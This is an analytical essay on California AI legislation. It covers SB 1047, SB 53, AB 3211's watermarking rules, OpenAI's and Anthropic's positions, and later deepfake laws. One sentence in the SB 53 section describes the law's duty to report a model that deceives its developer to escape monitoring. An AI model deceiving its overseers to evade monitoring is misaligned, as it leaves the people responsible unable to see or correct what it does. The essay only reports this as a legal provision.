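Those who wanted a stronger bill were more divided. Witold Wnuk argued that such a weak law would give AI companies moral licence to press ahead, and that its authors would share the blame when something went wrong. Mowshowitz did not think it would give anyone moral licence. The bill gave no legal licence, because a developer that followed its own plan could still be liable if the plan fell short of reasonable care.

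The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the amendments "broke my heart", complaining that the state could now act only after something very bad had happened and that rich companies would easily defeat the reasonable care standard. He still supported the bill, hoping it would make even one company think harder. David Manheim also regretted the changes and thought the bill was now unlikely to reduce the danger much, but the journalist Kelsey Piper still considered it an improvement, especially for whistleblowers.

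Marcus was broadly right about fines, but he overlooked the court orders that Anthropic had objected to. Mowshowitz thought the situation was "less dire and toothless" than Marcus feared, but agreed that some companies might gamble.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no minimum training cost. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and comply with a plan for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

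The penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own plan;
- fails to report a serious incident;
- does not comply with its own plan.

None of these requires harm to have occurred. California therefore did adopt enforcement before harm, in a form close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. The state can fine a company for breaking its promises, but it cannot fine one because its promises are too weak.

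| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against developers before harm | For a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Court orders for any violation; fines only for imminent danger | Fines for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or unreported incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
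| Contractors as whistleblowers | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Customer checks by computing providers | None | Required | None |

On all three complaints that Anthropic had called unaddressed in August 2024, SB 53 gave it what it wanted.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The same round of amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also replaced public risk assessments of models that companies use only internally with confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

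SB 53 also has no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Earlier proposals included a "kill switch" and outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law has neither.

The new definition of an incident may matter more than the longer deadline. SB 1047 would have made developers report a theft of model weights that merely raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, when a report is too late to be a warning. SB 53 treats deception by a model more strictly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. This doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it.

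Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the previous year's effort. Anthropic had described SB 1047 less harshly to Newsom in August 2024, when it called the required safety plans flexible and said companies would decide their details. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and authority for regulators to update the rules.

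### Anthropic's change of position in 2026

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in 2024 because nobody then knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic's own policies had taught him that if a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest dangers are left out. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

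He thought the risks were now clear, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity. He wanted rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's release. In August 2024 he had predicted that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, and he came to support them at about that time.

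In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law built on risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and control over the general pace of progress. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could stop companies from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and he still opposed a general pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

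Amodei also said that liability is not enough to ensure safety and that regulation is needed as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed, because the incentives "do not line up". The two men had disagreed on this principle in 2024.

This does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in 2024, since Amodei argues that the evidence has changed. But waiting had a drawback, and in June he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. SB 1047's yearly audits would have started in 2026. Its drafters had also anticipated the risk that did most to change Amodei's mind, since the bill covered hacking.

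Anthropic's old question of how officials can recognise an unsafe model in advance is still hard to answer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supported the power to block models but saw no way to avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He accepted such disputes because the alternative was to leave the decision to companies with a stake in the answer. He also went well beyond Amodei in wanting to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

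## AB 3211 and OpenAI's support for it

Mowshowitz had not planned to return to AB 3211 in his August post, but did so after learning that OpenAI supported it. OpenAI had announced its support within a week of telling Wiener that rules for frontier models belonged in federal law. Mowshowitz had called an earlier version "a stunningly terrible bill", so he looked at what legislators had changed and asked why OpenAI wanted it.

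### The case for labelling

Wicks argued that people were passing off AI-generated content as real in scams, sexual images made without consent, and disinformation about elections and public health. She wanted to make the origin of such content visible and ban tools for removing the marks that show it. Her statement appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 April.

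The staff described the bill as a simple plan in which AI systems would mark what they made as synthetic, cameras would mark what they recorded as real, and large platforms would show both marks to users. They saw no real alternative, because nobody could build a tool that perfectly identifies AI-generated content without such marks.

Suppose a video of a candidate confessing to fraud appears a week before an election. If a commercial AI system made it, hidden data in the file would show that. If a news crew filmed it, the camera's mark would support its authenticity. With neither mark, the platform would label the origin as unknown, and viewers would have reason to be careful. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) gave another reason to mark real recordings: people can dismiss genuine evidence by claiming that AI made it.

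The Assembly staff pointed to recent cases. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a candidate boasted about rigging the vote, and he lost. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A company in Hong Kong lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake.

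A label would have helped most with the Slovak recording, which did its damage on social media because listeners believed it. Labels would help less with phone calls, which no platform checks for hidden data, and with sexual deepfakes, which hurt their victims even when everyone knows they are fake.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of the campaign group California Common Cause, sponsored AB 3211. It told the committee that Congress was not acting and that California could drive change nationwide. Supporters of SB 1047 made much the same argument for their bill.

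OpenAI's reasons are known mainly from Reuters, which reviewed the company's letter to Wicks. Tong reported in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* that OpenAI considered watermarks and similar measures important, especially in an election year. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that new standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content". Mowshowitz spent several days asking state officials for the letter without getting a copy.

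### Mowshowitz's first reading

Dean Ball's warning about the bill, in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, was that developers would have to keep a database of digital fingerprints for any potentially deceptive content their systems produced, which he thought impossible for open-weight models. Mowshowitz found four provisions that alarmed him more:

- AI developers had to put an imperceptible and "maximally indelible" watermark in everything their systems made, including text. The bill defined this as a watermark as hard to remove as the best techniques allowed, with no allowance for cost or quality.
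- An existing system without watermarks could stay available only if its developer published a detector that an auditor found at least 99% accurate, or proved that nobody could mistake its output for human work.
- Developers had 24 hours to report a vulnerability or failure.
- The maximum fine was $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater.

Nobody knew how to build such a detector, and any useful model can produce output that passes for human work. So Mowshowitz concluded that the bill would ban essentially all existing language models and most other generative AI.

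That went too far for systems that companies run on their own servers. The 99% test applied only to systems with no watermark, so a company could have avoided it by adding one to its existing product. This was realistic for images, much harder for text, and harder still for open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Another clause would have stopped websites from offering models for download unless those models applied maximally indelible watermarks, and Mowshowitz knew of no language model that did.

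The Assembly's own staff had seen many of these problems. They warned that a screenshot can remove a watermark, and that someone can run a real photograph through an AI system to give it a false watermark. A public detector also helps forgers, who can alter a fake gradually until the detector misses it. The staff calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion, based on its 2023 revenue.

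The staff also doubted that watermarks would work on text. A text watermark usually shifts a model's word choices into a statistical pattern that a detector can find. The staff compared this to slipping the word "banana" into a document ten times. Nobody would notice in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would ruin one of a hundred words. The Assembly still passed the bill 62–0 with text included.

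Mowshowitz's warning was partly out of date when he published it. The 10 June version of the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) deleted the 99% clause and extended the 24-hour deadline to 96 hours. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) show that the 5% fine was removed on 24 June. Mowshowitz's post quotes one definition in wording that legislators adopted that same day, so he must have written the post after all three changes. He mostly described the version the Assembly had passed, so he was right about the unanimous vote but wrong about several terms of the bill then before the Senate.

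The 99% clause had been an exemption for older systems, so deleting it meant that every system needed a maximally indelible watermark. The June amendments did give developers more time by moving the starting date from February 2025 to July 2026.

### The text of 23 August

The last version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) as amended on 23 August, was a very different bill.

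| | Passed by the Assembly | 24 June | 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed content | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio |
| Standard for hidden data | Maximally indelible | Maximally indelible | Difficult to remove, allowing for quality and industry standards |
| Reports of failures | 24 hours | 96 hours | No rapid reports; test results within 90 days |
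| Chatbots must identify themselves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global revenue | $500,000, or $50,000 if unintentional | $100,000, or $25,000 if unintentional |

Mowshowitz's list of the changes is mostly accurate. He noted that audio clips no longer needed a spoken notice at both ends, that users no longer had to declare whether each upload was synthetic, and that the platform rules now applied only to platforms with at least two million monthly users in California.

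Mowshowitz's most important claim was that the bill "no longer cares about LLMs or text at all". Legislators probably intended this, since they deleted "text" from the definition of synthetic content and dropped academic dishonesty from the harms listed at the start of the bill. But the new definition covers "information, including images, videos, and audio", and in a statute "including" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. The bill required developers to mark their synthetic content if their systems could produce realistic depictions of people or events. ChatGPT could already make pictures in 2024, so an official could have argued that its text needed marking too. A court would probably have rejected that argument because of the deletions.

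The rules for platforms were more likely to cover text. Platforms had to label a user's "content" as having unknown provenance if it carried no readable provenance data, and the bill did not limit "content" to pictures and sound. Read literally, this covered ordinary posts and private messages. Even if it covered only images and recordings, nearly every old photograph online would have carried the label. A coalition of trade groups had warned in April that people would start to ignore labels that appeared everywhere, and this clause made that likely.

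Mowshowitz left the cut in penalties off his list, although he had repeated the 5% figure in his summary of the old version. One intentional violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion under that version, but it would have taken 67,000 to reach the same total under the final text. The bill did not say whether each unlabelled video counted as a separate violation, so a large platform could still have faced heavy penalties.

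He also overlooked a change important for open-weight models. Websites could now host a model that did not mark its own output, as long as the model allowed its developer to add provenance data. But the bill still had no minimum size for developers, whereas SB 1047 applied only at training costs of $100 million or more. A student who modified an image generator and published it would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI, though the student could have used another company's marking and detection tools.

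Mowshowitz called the new version "a vast improvement" but still opposed it. He thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, because deepfakes were not a big enough problem to justify the annoyance or the risk that the rules were broader than they looked. He accepted that someone more worried about fake audio and video could reasonably disagree. His verdict on the final text was fair, though it would have been a little milder if he had noticed the lower penalties.

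### Why OpenAI might have backed the bill

Mowshowitz offered three possible explanations for OpenAI's support. One was that OpenAI backed AB 3211 as a tactic, to give Newsom an alternative to SB 1047 if he felt pressure to sign some AI bill. The timing fits, since both bills were awaiting their final votes. But Newsom could have signed both or neither, and he would have had other alternatives, since legislators had introduced 65 AI bills that session. No public evidence shows that this was OpenAI's reasoning.

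Another explanation for OpenAI's support was commercial. For about a year, OpenAI had held back a text watermark that it measured as 99.9% effective. By Mowshowitz's account, it feared losing customers who did not want teachers or colleagues to know that ChatGPT had written their work. A law that made every company watermark text would have removed that fear and hurt any rival that lacked the technology. Mowshowitz believed that no other company had anything similar.

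This explanation fits the version of the bill that the Assembly passed, but not the August version, which almost certainly did not cover text. OpenAI was also not alone, since Google had announced text watermarking for its Gemini chatbot in May 2024.

Much therefore depends on which version OpenAI was supporting, which is unclear from the Reuters report. However, in his letter, Kwon used the word "photorealistic", which legislators added to the bill's opening section in August, when they removed text. He could have chosen the word independently, but it suggests that OpenAI had pictures in mind.

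Mowshowitz's last explanation was that OpenAI sincerely thought the bill was good, but he doubted that this was the main reason. Other companies' behaviour makes this explanation more plausible. Kobie reported in *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* that the Software Alliance, a trade group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, had earlier called AB 3211 "unworkable", partly because of its deadlines for reporting watermark failures. After legislators removed those deadlines, Microsoft and Adobe reportedly supported the bill too. OpenAI was already attaching provenance data to pictures from its DALL·E 3 image generator. Most likely, these companies supported the amended bill because it required something they approved of and mostly did already. That would still have given them an advantage over smaller developers, but much less of one than a monopoly on text watermarks.

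### Was OpenAI inconsistent?

Mowshowitz thought nobody could reasonably support AB 3211 and also say California should leave AI to the federal government. He called AB 3211 a federal law "in California guise", because companies would in practice have to follow it everywhere.

OpenAI's claim was narrower. It had asked for federal control only of frontier models and had accepted a role for states on deepfakes. A company can consistently hold that the federal government should deal with biological weapons while California may regulate fake videos. Mowshowitz knew about this distinction but did not think it was valid.

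He had a stronger case against OpenAI's warnings of slower innovation and departing engineers. AB 3211 would have applied to far more developers than SB 1047, including individuals, and would have affected companies outside the state just as much. It would also have sent technical test reports to the Department of Technology, which mainly runs the state government's own computer systems. If state rules scare away talent and state agencies lack expertise, those objections apply to AB 3211 too. OpenAI's position on national security was consistent, but its economic objections to SB 1047 look selective.

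### What California passed instead

The Senate never voted on AB 3211. On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file, where the Senate puts bills it is not going to take up, and it died there. The official record gives no reason.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, which was narrower than AB 3211, did become law. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as the law is called, applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, so it does not cover the student with a modified image generator. Developers of these systems must put hidden data in the images, video and audio the systems generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden data must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far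 as technically feasible. This is closer to the "maximally indelible" standard than AB 3211's final wording was.

SB 942 left out cameras and platforms. Wicks brought them back in 2025 with AB 853, which Newsom signed that October. It also delayed the start of SB 942, which had been due in January 2026, and set dates for each group:

- 2 August 2026 for the AI developers covered by SB 942;
- 1 January 2027 for platforms with more than two million monthly users, and for websites that host AI systems;
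- 1 January 2028 for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders.

Platforms must tell users when provenance data is available and let them inspect it. They no longer have to mark everything else as unknown, which was the requirement most likely to produce meaningless labels. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of AB 853, the penalty for AI developers is $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. A developer that committed one violation every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million.

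California adopted most of Wicks's plan within fourteen months of AB 3211's failure, with size limits for developers and more time to prepare. Legislators were still revising the law in 2026. Another Wicks bill, AB 2713, would let platforms offer provenance data as a separate download instead of leaving it attached to the picture. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the separate data would have to be in a format that is hard to add to unrelated content, to keep people from using a real photograph's record to make a fake look authentic. Becker's SB 1000, which would also revise the law, passed the Senate 33–1 before its June hearing in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2026).

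### Federal action on deepfakes

Mowshowitz opposed AB 3211 partly because he thought it could wait. He was confident that the federal government would deal with deepfakes if necessary, and he thought acting slightly too late would do little harm. He did not say this about SB 1047, because a society can recover from fake videos but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, less than nine months after Mowshowitz's post. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. For sexual deepfakes, removing the image is a better remedy than labeling it.

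The act does not require provenance data, and it does not cover fake political speeches or financial scams. Federal regulators already had some power over those. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that robocall law covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million. Mowshowitz was therefore right about the deepfakes that most directly harm individuals, but California adopted the labelling rules he thought unnecessary.

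He was less convincing about the harm of waiting. The Assembly staff had described a Southern California school where classmates passed around digitally manipulated images of sixteen eighth-grade students. A federal law a year later could not undo that harm. AB 3211 would not have prevented it either, since the bill would not have taken effect until July 2026, and a label would not have made the pictures much less cruel.
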